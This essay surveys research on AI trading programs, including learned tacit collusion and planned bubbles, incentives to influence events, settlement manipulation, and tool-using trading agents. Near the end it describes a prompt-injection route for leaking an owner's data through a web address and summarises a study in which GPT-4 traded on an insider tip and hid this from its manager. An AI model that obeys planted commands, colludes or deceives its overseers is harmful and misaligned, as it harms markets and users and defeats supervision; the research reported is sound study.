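Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy together raise the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all their shares.

| What they do | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 3,000 and 4,500 | $7.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

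When each trader buys 4,000 shares, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. Both would earn more if each bought 3,000, but then either could gain another $2,250 by buying 4,500 while the other stayed at 3,000.

The temptation disappears if cheating leads to competition in later rounds. Each round of competition costs a trader $2,000 compared with holding back. If a trader values next round's profit at 95% of the same profit now, two rounds of competition cost $3,705 in today's terms, more than the $2,250 gained by cheating. But the other traders have to notice the cheating, and since orders are anonymous, their main clue is the price.

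### A market of Q-learning traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether programs learn to hold back on their own. Its simulated market extends Kyle's model to several informed traders and repeated rounds. In each round of the main experiments, two programs receive the exact value of a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and submit orders. Besides Kyle's noise traders, the market has *information-insensitive* investors, who buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, without using the price to infer the asset's value. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep it accurate while holding few assets.

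The programs use Q-learning, as Byrd's did. Each keeps its estimates of long-term profit in a table, where Q(s, x) is the entry for action x in situation s. After every round it updates one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × best Q(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, and best Q(s′) is the highest estimate in the table for that situation. The discount factor ρ is the weight on future profit, 0.95 in the main experiments. The weight on the newest result, α, is set at 0.01. If an entry is 100 and the bracket is −100 after an unlucky round, the entry drops to 98.

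A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. With 15 possible order sizes, each table has 46,500 entries. At first the programs choose orders at random, then they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. They cannot communicate, and each is rewarded only for its own profit.

### Punishment after a price move

With little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, the price shows fairly accurately how much the two programs have traded. In nearly all the simulations, the programs then settled on a *price-trigger* strategy. They held back while the price stayed close to its usual level for an asset of that value, and traded aggressively after it moved too far from that level.

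Dou and colleagues tested this after training by moving the price with an unexpected noise order. A small push had no effect on the programs' next orders, on average. Three larger pushes, of very different sizes, all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next round and a weaker reaction in the round after. The researchers also forced one program to trade more for a single round. It earned more and its rival earned less, then both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit from collusion fell to zero. This is the best evidence that the programs' reactions to prices sustained the collusion.

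While orders are still random, aggressive ones earn the most on average, so both programs start out competing. Competition moves the price a long way and earns little, so the programs lower their estimates for situations that follow a large price move. Trading aggressively after a small price move leads to those situations, so its estimate also falls, eventually below that of a cautious order. Both programs then switch to cautious orders, which now earn more. They still trade aggressively after a large price move, which punishes cheating without either program detecting it.

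Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, which is roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. The gain is small because two traders have little to gain from colluding; in the example above, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more. By the same arithmetic, a perfect cartel of ten traders would earn about three times the competitive profit, but the paper's theory predicts that larger groups capture less of the possible gain.

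### Caution learned from bad luck

When noise trading is heavy, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did, and the programs do not develop price triggers. They still earned more than competitive profits because they made the same mistake.

Suppose a cautious order earns 18 on average and an aggressive one earns 20, but the aggressive order sometimes loses heavily because noise traders push the price in the same direction. If good luck raises the program's estimate for the aggressive order to 25, the program keeps choosing it and the estimate drifts back toward 20. If bad luck lowers the estimate to 15, the program switches to the cautious order. Once it has stopped experimenting, it never collects the results that would correct the error. The program therefore tends to abandon aggressive orders one after another.

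Either program could earn more by trading more aggressively, but because both trade too cautiously, the price moves less and both earn more than they would in competition. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the price-trigger kind collusion through "artificial intelligence".

| | Price trigger | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors | Heavy noise trading, or few information-insensitive investors |
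| Response when one program trades more | Both trade aggressively | None |
| Effect of more noise trading | Less extra profit | More extra profit |
| Who mainly pays for the extra profit | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

When there are few information-insensitive investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value, as in Kyle's model. Informed traders then have to keep their orders small to hide what they know, so the price mostly reflects noise and cannot serve as a trigger.

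Both kinds of collusion make the market less liquid and prices less informative. In the two-trader example, the price closes $8 of the $12 gap when the traders compete but only $6 when they hold back. A manager would therefore learn less from the share price. Limits on order size would not help, because the harm comes from trading too little.

### Whether to call it collusion

In the Bloomberg Law column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". Brown counted 322 variants of it in their 44-page paper and asked how anyone can have a secret agreement without an agreement, or do wrong without intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behavior, as traders jointly earning more than they would in competition while each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating.

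Brown's objection is persuasive for the learning bias, because those programs neither monitor nor punish each other. "Shared error" would describe their behavior better. The objection is weaker for the price trigger, where each program gives up an immediate gain because taking it would trigger aggressive trading by the others. Members of a cartel do the same, whether or not there is any intent to collude here. Prices would also be no more informative if this were called ordinary market behavior.

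It is unclear how much the experiment shows about real firms. The simulations took between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds to settle, which at one round per second of American trading hours is between three and a half and 8,500 years. Firms could instead train in a simulator, where a whole experiment takes hours on a large computer, but they have no access to their competitors' programs and would have to train against copies of their own or against guesses. The main experiments gave every program the same algorithm and settings, so they don't show whether programs that learned to cooperate with their copies would also cooperate with different ones.

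Dou and colleagues answer that they kept the programs simple as a proof of concept, and that longer memories strengthened price-trigger collusion. They also expect firms to end up with similar programs because many will build on the same underlying models. When they let the programs choose how advanced their learning should be, the programs settled on less advanced versions, although any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. This result is hard to apply to real markets, where competing firms make that choice and have a strong incentive to upgrade.

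In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because programs, unlike human volunteers, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. This removes one common worry about experiments, but it does not show that the simulated market resembles a real one, where new competitors arrive and trading conditions change long before billions of rounds have passed.

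### Bubbles that take planning

Besides restraining their own trading, informed programs that collude can jointly push prices away from an asset's value. Dou (2026) presents a model of this, from further work with Goldstein and Ji, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. The model adds *positive-feedback* investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who would trade against a mispricing but have limited means to do so.

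Goldstein describes a case in which the asset's value rises. The programs buy together and push the price above the new value, and the trend followers push it further. The programs then sell until the price returns to the asset's value. Goldstein (2026) calls this reversal "crash-like" in the slides for the same talk. The programs can also drive a price too low and then buy back.

Coordinating a bubble is harder than ordinary collusion for two reasons. The first is that the plan can fail just as it becomes valuable, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*. Suppose two programs have pushed a share worth $100 up to $120. Each does better by selling just before the other, and if one is likely to sell early, the other does better by selling earlier still. The second reason is that a program that spoils the plan before a large bubble forms is difficult to punish.

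The programs in this study overcame both problems with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which Goldstein describes as similar to the earlier price triggers but more complex. The basic Q-learning programs did not produce the same bubbles, so the researchers had to add a planning module, which helps a program anticipate how its current orders will affect later conditions. Even then, the programs converged on bubbles when trend following was strong.

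This result goes beyond Mizuta's pump and dump by showing that several programs can coordinate such a scheme without communicating. The scheme still depends on investors who keep chasing prices after being caught out and on arbitrageurs who cannot sell enough to stop the rise. The flash crash showed that limited arbitrage is a realistic assumption for some markets, at least at times. It is unknown how many real investors chase trends strongly enough to support a coordinated bubble.

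### A run on a simulated fund

A learning bias that raises profits in one market can cause a run in another. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026 by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares Q-learning programs with language models as investors in a mutual fund. Each investor decides whether to withdraw its money before the fund's investment matures. If many withdraw, the fund has to sell illiquid assets, which hurts those who stay.

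Suppose leaving a fund pays $100, while staying pays $110 if everyone else stays and $80 if everyone else leaves. Each investor should then do what it expects the others to do, so either everyone staying or everyone leaving can sustain itself. Staying is best whatever the others do if the fund's investment is good enough, and leaving is best if the investment is bad enough. Both kinds of program chose correctly in these extreme cases.

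In between, the Q-learning programs all switched from staying to leaving at a sharp threshold. They settled on the choice that is better for an investor with no idea what the others will do. In the example, that choice is to leave, because staying is worth only $95 on average if both outcomes are equally likely. The language models made different predictions about what the others would do, even with identical prompts, and only some of them left.

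Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default without changing the average return. For example, instead of a certain $110, staying might pay about $122 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. An investor who cares only about averages should make the same choice as before, and the language models did. The Q-learning programs left far too often, even when the investment was strong. After a default, a program lowers its estimate of what staying pays, and by leaving it misses the experience that would correct the estimate. Researchers call this the *hot stove effect*. The trading programs discarded aggressive orders in a very similar way, which raised the traders' profits, whereas here the effect made the fund's investors worse off.

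In a third test, each investor received a slightly different, imprecise signal about the quality of the investment. The language models' choices now matched much more closely, and they switched at about the point economic theory predicts. Some of the Q-learning programs left and others stayed.

In an interview about the study, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes language models as "the safer choice" if the main goal is financial stability. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one simulated game. Language models were probably trained on the theory used to judge them, so their agreement with it may partly reflect recall. Anand and colleagues take the models' disagreement in the middle range as evidence that they were not merely repeating known solutions, but this argument does not apply to the third test, where the models did match the theory.

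### Markets made up of language models

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) let language models trade with one another. They used 14 models, in markets of either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two models. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, which averages 0.7. A share was therefore worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout the 20 periods. At the end, the researchers bought back all the shares for a fixed amount.

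The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate, but bubbles still formed in some markets. Like many human investors, the agents tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, and they expected recent price changes to continue. They acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. The agents wrote down their plans before each set of orders. During bubbles, these plans included buying because the price was rising and holding shares for a while as the bubble grew before selling.

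This differs from the collusion and the planned bubbles because nobody trained these models to profit in the market. Ouyang and Sui suggest that the models picked up human habits from their training text. The market's rules may also have contributed to the bubbles. Agents could not borrow shares to bet on a fall, so an agent that estimated that the price was too high could only sell the shares it held.

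Bubbles were smaller when the prompts discouraged the human-like biases and larger when the prompts encouraged them. Ouyang and Sui see such prompts as a possible tool for regulators. But a badly written prompt in a popular trading product could make many customers' agents more prone to chase prices.

### Whether shared models produce shared trades

Many traders may soon rely on the same few language models. The reason to worry is partly statistical. If N traders place orders of a typical size q, and each pair of orders has correlation c, the typical size of their combined net order is

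q × √(N + N(N − 1)c)

If 1,000 traders typically order 100 shares each and their decisions are unrelated, their combined net order is typically about 3,200 shares, because most purchases and sales cancel out. With a correlation of 0.1 between their decisions, it is about 32,000, ten times as much. If they all make the same decision, it is 100,000. A slight tendency to agree can therefore matter even when any two traders usually seem to act independently.

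The Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England have all warned that common models could make markets move together and amplify stress, according to *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a 2026 CNA commentary. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could either destabilize or steady the financial system, depending on how others respond. Anand and colleagues summarize later work in which Danielsson and Uthemann model how common data and high speed could make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt.

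These are arguments and models, and the measurements so far cover only how widely AI is used. CNA cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, a betting market for future events. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Both figures suggest that AI use is common, at least in these settings, but neither measures whether the users make the same trades.

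Experiments give mixed answers on whether copies of one model act alike. In the fund game, copies disagreed when they had nothing to coordinate on and agreed once they had signals about the investment. The copies in Ouyang and Sui's markets did not always act alike either, because if all 20, with identical holdings, had wanted to buy at the same moment, nobody would have sold to them. But they all tended to expect price changes to continue, which can push many orders in the same direction without making them identical. False news could have a similar effect, since Wang and Saxena found that it often changed a language model's trading decision, and many copies might read the same report.

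This effect will be difficult to find in real trading, because traders also act alike when they read the same news, hold the same assets or face the same rules. British pension funds, for example, acted alike in 2022 without any shared model. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which traders rely on which programs, and Goldstein notes that researchers lack this data. According to CNA, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that the financial system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, though it expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly.

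## Whether a profit-seeking trader gains a reason to influence events outside the market

The simulated traders that learned to manipulate prices or collude made their money by trading. But most assets also gain or lose value because of events outside the market, such as a court ruling or a harvest. Someone who owns an asset profits when such an event raises its value, and so has a reason to influence the event.

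### How large the reason is, and when it matters

Suppose an asset is worth V₁ if an event happens and V₀ if it doesn't. A trader who holds q units and raises the probability of the event by Δp expects to gain

q × (V₁ − V₀) × Δp

less whatever the influence costs. For a trader with a short position, q is negative.

Suppose a drug company's shares will be worth $60 if a regulator approves its new drug and $40 if not. A fund that owns 1 million shares gains $200,000 for each percentage point it adds to the chance of approval, while somebody who owns 100 shares gains $20. A fund that is short 1 million shares gains $200,000 for each point it takes away. The trader has to take the position before others see the change coming, because their trades would otherwise move the price first.

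A possible gain affects what a trading program does only under three conditions:

1. The *payoff condition*: the program's reward depends on the event.
2. The *action condition*: something the program can do affects the event.
3. The *discovery condition*: training or planning finds that action.

A program that owns a drug company's shares would profit if the regulator approved the company's drug. If the program can only place orders, it almost certainly can't influence that decision, because the regulator judges the drug by its clinical trials, not the company's share price. With an email account, the program could write to the regulator, but it would still have to work out what to write.

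### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have given the payoff and action conditions a precise form. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the system's decision D, and another is the utility U that it maximizes. A variable X has *value of control* if the system could do better by setting X itself. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if the decision can change the expected utility by way of X. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path

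D → X → U

with any number of steps in between. In the drug example, an arrow runs from the approval to the profit, but none runs from the orders to the approval. The approval therefore has value of control and no instrumental control incentive. An email account could add the missing arrow, and so could a decision maker who reacts to the share price.

The diagram shows whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, so a path worth one cent counts the same as a path worth a million dollars. Drawing it also requires knowing where the arrows go, which is hard in a market because the developer of a trading program rarely knows who acts on the price. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

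Even if influencing outside events would raise a program's profit, the program may not discover this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will receive later. The paper calls an incentive *present* if a behavior would improve performance, *revealed* if the system would learn that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

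In one of their tests, a learner chooses in each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate, and simple learners rarely did. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward formula had not changed.

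A trading firm does something similar when it retires its least profitable programs every quarter and gives more money to the best. A program built to count only the next minute's profit could survive because its orders happen to change something that pays off weeks later. This would be much slower than in the experiment, since a firm compares few programs and luck explains much of the difference between them. Still, a short-sighted reward is weaker protection against outside influence by the program than it looks. Krueger and colleagues describe training on data that the learner cannot affect as a common but "potentially brittle" way to hide such incentives.

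### Selling shares until the company cancels a good project

A trader can sometimes influence events outside the market just by placing orders. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) models a trader who profits by misleading a company's manager through the share price.

The company can invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the manager doesn't know which. A speculator sometimes knows which it is. In each of two rounds of trading, the speculator can buy one block of shares, sell one or do nothing, and a noise trader does one of the three at random. The market maker sets the price from their combined order, as in Kyle's model. The manager also sees the combined orders, then decides whether to invest.

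Suppose the project adds $10 a share if it is good and costs $6 a share if it is bad. On average it adds $2, so the manager will invest unless the market gives a warning. Let a block be 100,000 shares, and let the speculator know the project's quality 80% of the time. A speculator who knows the project is bad sells, so the manager is right to treat selling as bad news. An uninformed speculator can exploit this:

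1. The speculator sells a block short in the first round. If the noise trader happens to buy, the total is zero, and the market values the project at $3.33 a share.
2. The speculator sells another block in the second round. Unless the noise trader buys again, the total is negative.
3. The manager takes the selling as bad news and cancels the project.
4. The project now adds nothing to the share price, so the speculator can buy back the first block for $3.33 a share less than it sold for.

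The $3.33 is higher than the average of $2 because the market maker expects that trading in the second round may warn the manager off a bad project. The speculator's profit depends on when the orders show that somebody is selling:

| When the selling shows | Probability | Manager's decision | Speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 6 in 9 | Cancels | $0 |
| Second round | 2 in 9 | Cancels | $333,000 |
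| Never | 1 in 9 | Invests | $133,000 |

The average profit is about $89,000. Half of it comes from the cancellation of a worthwhile project. The other half comes from selling at a price that reflects the possibility of an informed speculator, when this speculator knows there isn't one.

A speculator can't profit in the same way by buying. Suppose the project loses money on average, so the manager will invest only after good news from the market. An uninformed speculator can buy shares, raise the price and persuade the manager to invest. But the project still loses money on average, and the speculator now owns shares in the company paying for it. Misleading the manager leads to worse decisions whether the speculator buys or sells, and only a short seller gains when the company does badly as a result.

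The strategy works only if the manager is ready to cancel. In the example, Goldstein and Guembel's condition for this holds if the speculator is informed more than 40% of the time. The speculator must also be informed at least sometimes. Traders who never have information would lose money by copying the strategy, because they would sometimes sell while an informed speculator was buying. A program that has no way to learn about companies is therefore in a poor position to use it. Manipulation also can't become too common, because managers would then do better to ignore the share price.

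Later theory makes the strategy look more fragile. In the model of *Price Informativeness and Corporate Investment*, the incentive to manipulate disappears once short selling becomes moderately expensive. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage*, point out that short sellers with real bad news can be hurt by the manager's reaction, because a manager who learns of a problem may fix it and raise the company's value.

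The findings that managers learn from share prices support one of the model's assumptions, but they don't show that anyone has carried out the strategy. Goldstein and Guembel mention a study in which heavily shorted shares were more likely to leave the stock exchange. This pattern fits their model, but it would also appear if short sellers were good at spotting failing companies.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

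The manager in the model reacts to the price because the price serves as a public forecast. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences what it predicts. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Perdomo and colleagues founded this field in 2020, although economists had studied the problem in the 1950s.

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose the probability of a fuel shortage is 90% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts, and the government will act if the published forecast is 50% or more. A forecast of 50% or more then lowers the probability to 10%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 90%, so every forecast is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast becomes possible if the forecaster makes suitable conditional predictions,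 such as one for each choice the government could make. Even then, the usual scoring rules generally fail to reward the correct forecast.

A trader who wants to influence an event by moving its forecast needs to know which way people will react. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that forecasts are most likely to be self-fulfilling when the people who read them also determine the outcome, as with market expectations of interest rates. In an election, voters and donors see polls and news as well as market odds. High odds may attract donations, but they may also persuade a candidate's supporters that they needn't vote. A program that bought a candidate's contracts to improve the candidate's chances could therefore reduce them.

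### Whether manipulators can move a prediction market

In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. A trader who hopes to influence the event through its price has to keep that price wrong long enough for people to act on it.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives a reason to doubt that manipulating a price works. It adds a trader who wants the price to be near some target to a version of Kyle's model. If the other traders are unsure what the target is, the manipulator's orders act much like noise. This makes trading on real information more profitable, which can attract more such trading and make the price more accurate on average.

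The result depends on other traders having enough money and information to respond. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence against the view that these markets resist manipulation. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) allows for lasting effects, partly because traders learn from the price and so come to share some of the manipulator's error. It also predicts that markets with more traders are harder to move. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large biased trader among others who partly follow the market price, and treats temporary errors as a real possibility. Large, active markets are probably safe from most manipulators most of the time, but small ones may not be.

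All of these works deal with false prices, whereas *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) deals with traders who change the event itself. Suppose a company lets its engineers bet on whether a product will ship on time. An engineer who has bet on a delay can cause one. Better-informed traders cannot correct the price that predicts a delay, because it turns out to be right.

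### A bomb and a thermometer

On April 11, 2017, a man set off roadside bombs beside the bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, injuring a player. He had bought put options, which gain value when a share price falls, for about €26,000 and hoped to make half a million euros, according to prosecutors cited in *German man sentenced to 14 years in jail for bomb attack*. He left letters at the scene that suggested an Islamist motive. In November 2018 a court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison, as DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reports. He admitted the bombing but said he had wanted to make money, not to hurt anyone, according to Reuters' *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14 years behind bars* (2018).

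His options gave him the motive, and he hoped to gain about 19 times his stake. But he could not have harmed the team by trading on an exchange. Other investors had similar reasons to want the price to fall, and almost none of them would consider a bomb. So human traders also have moral and legal restraints that the formula leaves out.

A smaller case from 2026 concerns how an event was recorded. The prediction market Polymarket offered bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris and settled them with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On April 6 and April 15, the readings jumped by several degrees within minutes. According to Fanatik's *Schema incredibilă prin care a măsluit un pariu pe meteo!*, which cites the *Financial Times*, one account turned less than $30 into $13,990 on the first day, and another turned $119 into $21,000 on the second. The French weather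 service filed a criminal complaint.

Allyn (2026), in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, reported for NPR that police were investigating suspected tampering, which had not been confirmed at that point. If somebody did heat the sensor, they changed only the reading that settled the bets, not the weather in Paris. This could still have harmed people other than the bettors, because, as The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike* notes, the airport uses the same sensors to manage flights.

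The case complicates a claim that prediction markets make about weather bets. In August 2026 the rival market Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company to settle some of these bets. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, described the weather as something people have very little control over, which makes insider trading harder, but people have much more control over a thermometer.

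### Orders that decide a five-minute bet

In another group of Polymarket contracts, traders appear to have changed the outcome just by placing orders. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The contract settled on an average of prices from several large exchanges at a single moment. Anyone who held it could try to move that average by trading Bitcoin just before the window closed.

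Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance. After the launch, the net flow of orders in the last ten seconds before each deadline rose by about 50%. The increase was largest when the bet was nearly even and a small push could decide it. In those windows about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests the orders did not reflect new information about Bitcoin.

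They then picked out the 10% of windows with the most unusual late order flow, without using the contract's price or outcome. A side that traders gave a 90% to 100% chance just before the deadline normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when the unusual late orders pushed against it. Hedging is an unlikely explanation, because a bet that is almost decided leaves very little risk to hedge.

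Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, as probable manipulators and estimated their gains at $8.2 million in two months. That figure is less certain than the evidence from order flow because they chose wallets that had profited in the suspicious windows, and some owners may only have been lucky.

In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds. Under that rule, pushing the price during only the last ten seconds moves the settlement price a sixth as far as before. The late bursts of orders largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer changed which bets won.

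### Which condition fails for programs that only place orders

Most traders are too small for any of this to be worthwhile. The owner of 100 shares in the drug company would gain only $20 a point, too little to justify writing a letter. Many trading programs also avoid large positions. A market maker tries to keep its position, and therefore q, near zero. Together, the high-frequency traders in the flash crash held enough contracts to gain or lose about $2 million from a 1% move in the index, but they did not hold them long enough to influence many events outside the market.

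Size and speed therefore weaken the payoff condition, but they don't remove it for a program that manages a large fund and holds shares for months. For such a program, the action condition fails for most events, because no sequence of orders can affect a clinical trial, a football team's bus or the temperature in Paris.

It can hold for decisions that people base on prices, such as the investment in Goldstein and Guembel's model, but the discovery condition usually fails there. A program that learns from replayed prices gets no response to its own orders, and none of the simulated markets in which programs learned to manipulate included a company that might cancel a project. Learning from live trading would be slow, since a company makes few large investment decisions and the result of each appears months later, when many other things have also moved the price.

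Neither obstacle applies to the five-minute Bitcoin contract. It settled 288 times a day and paid out almost at once, so a program that traded both Bitcoin and the contract could plausibly have learned this strategy by trial and error. No one knows whether any did, because people could just as easily have written it into their programs.

| Event | Can orders affect it? | Would a program find out by trial and error? |
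|---|---|---|
| A drug approval or the weather | No | There is nothing to find |
| A company's investment decision | Sometimes, over weeks or months | Unlikely |
| A contract that settles on a price at one moment | Yes, within seconds | Plausibly |

A language model may not need trial and error to find these strategies, because its training text can include economics papers and news reports that describe them. The discovery condition is therefore a weak safeguard for trading agents built on such models. But agents that can only place orders still cannot influence the drug regulator, even if they can accurately estimate what its decision is worth.

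## Language-model trading agents that can also search, write and send messages

The developers or owners of many language-model trading agents let them use the web, run code and send messages as well as place orders.

### The parts of a trading agent

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the broker's trading agent before release, describes the agent as a language model together with tools, skills and memory. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that other software carries out, such as looking up a price or buying ten shares. The software adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes this alternation of reasoning and acting as a common design.

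Memory lets an agent carry information from one session to the next, so it can act next month on something it read today, even if it was false. In FinMem, a design that Aldridge and colleagues discuss, a working memory summarizes recent prices and news, and three long-term layers hold older material. Daily news goes into the shallow layer and quarterly reports into the intermediate one.

| Part | What it adds to placing orders | Direct reach outside the market |
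|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps notes and plans between sessions | None by itself |
| Market data | Supplies prices, positions and past orders | Very little |
| Web search and browsing | Finds public text, and sends requests to other computers | Yes, though it is easy to overlook |
| Code | Makes calculations, and writes and runs other programs | Yes, if the computer is online |
| Messaging | Sends emails and public posts | Yes, to people |
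| Payment card | Buys goods and services | Yes, to businesses |
| Brokerage connection | Places and cancels the orders themselves | Only through prices |

A messaging tool also makes it cheap to try to influence other people. A small shareholder in the drug company had too little to gain to bother writing to the regulator, but a language model can write the letter for a few cents. The regulator would probably ignore it, but other investors might react to a rumor like the false tariff headline of April 2025.

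### When a search tool is not read-only

A search tool can reveal an agent's plans even though its purpose is to bring information in, because each search sends out a query. If an agent searches for "Acme takeover financing" shortly before buying Acme shares, the search company learns what the agent may be about to do.

An agent can also leak private data just by opening a web page, because the page's address can contain the data. For example, hidden text on one page might instruct the agent to open an address that ends with its owner's account balance. If the agent obeys, whoever runs the site at that address can read the balance in the site's records. Wang and Saxena found that commands planted in text usually failed against their trading agent, but an attacker can put the same command on thousands of pages and needs only one success.

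Some links trigger an action, such as confirming a subscription, as soon as a browser opens them. A browsing tool that can fill in forms can also post comments or open accounts. A developer who classes such a tool as read-only under IMDA's framework will underestimate what the agent can do. A tool that only searches a stored collection of documents is much closer to read-only.

### An insider tip and a false explanation

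An agent that writes messages can mislead the people who supervise it. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) showed this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. GPT-4 played a trader at a fictional investment firm, where it could look up market information, trade shares and exchange messages with colleagues.

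The researchers put GPT-4 under pressure. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed much better results. GPT-4 searched for promising low-risk trades but found none, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading.

GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it hid the real reason from its manager, for example by crediting market trends. It usually kept to the false explanation when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. Reducing the pressure or instructing it not to trade on inside information made the trade less common, but it sometimes made the trade even when told that insider trading was illegal.

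The researchers adjusted the scenario to GPT-4 during development, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent at a real firm would do the same. The experiment shows that a model can break a rule and conceal it without being told to do either. Checking orders can miss this kind of violation, because GPT-4's order was an ordinary purchase of shares and nothing in its price or size revealed the tip. An order-only program could not have received the tip as a message or lied about it afterward.

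*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reused the scenario with Llama 3.3, a newer model from Meta, to test a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In these tests, the detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations. Llama 3.3 is also old by now, and the study measured the detector more than the model's honesty. Results from a current model would be hard to interpret, because the model may recognize the well-known experiment from its training text and change its behavior.

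### Seventeen days of trading with real money

Besides misconduct, another worry is that a trading agent will trade badly. In October and November 2025 the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency perpetuals on Hyperliquid for about 17 days, starting with $10,000 of real money.

| Model | Approximate return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
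| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together the models lost about 28% of their money. One 17-day run can't establish which model trades best, though the ranking attracted a lot of attention. Suppose a leveraged account typically gains or loses 6% in a day. The standard deviation of its return over 17 days is then 6% × √17, or about 25%. If six unskilled traders traded independently and paid no costs, there would be roughly a 70% chance that at least one gained 22% or more. With daily swings of that size, a trader whose true average gain was 0.5% a day would need about 576 days to show with reasonable confidence that the gain wasn't luck.

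The contest suggests that these models, with these prompts, were not reliably profitable. It provides no evidence about search or messaging, because Nof1 gave the models numerical market data without news and allowed them only to trade. More capable models have since replaced all six.

### Robinhood's agents

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services. They trade from a separate account that the customer funds, so an agent cannot spend the rest of the customer's money. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

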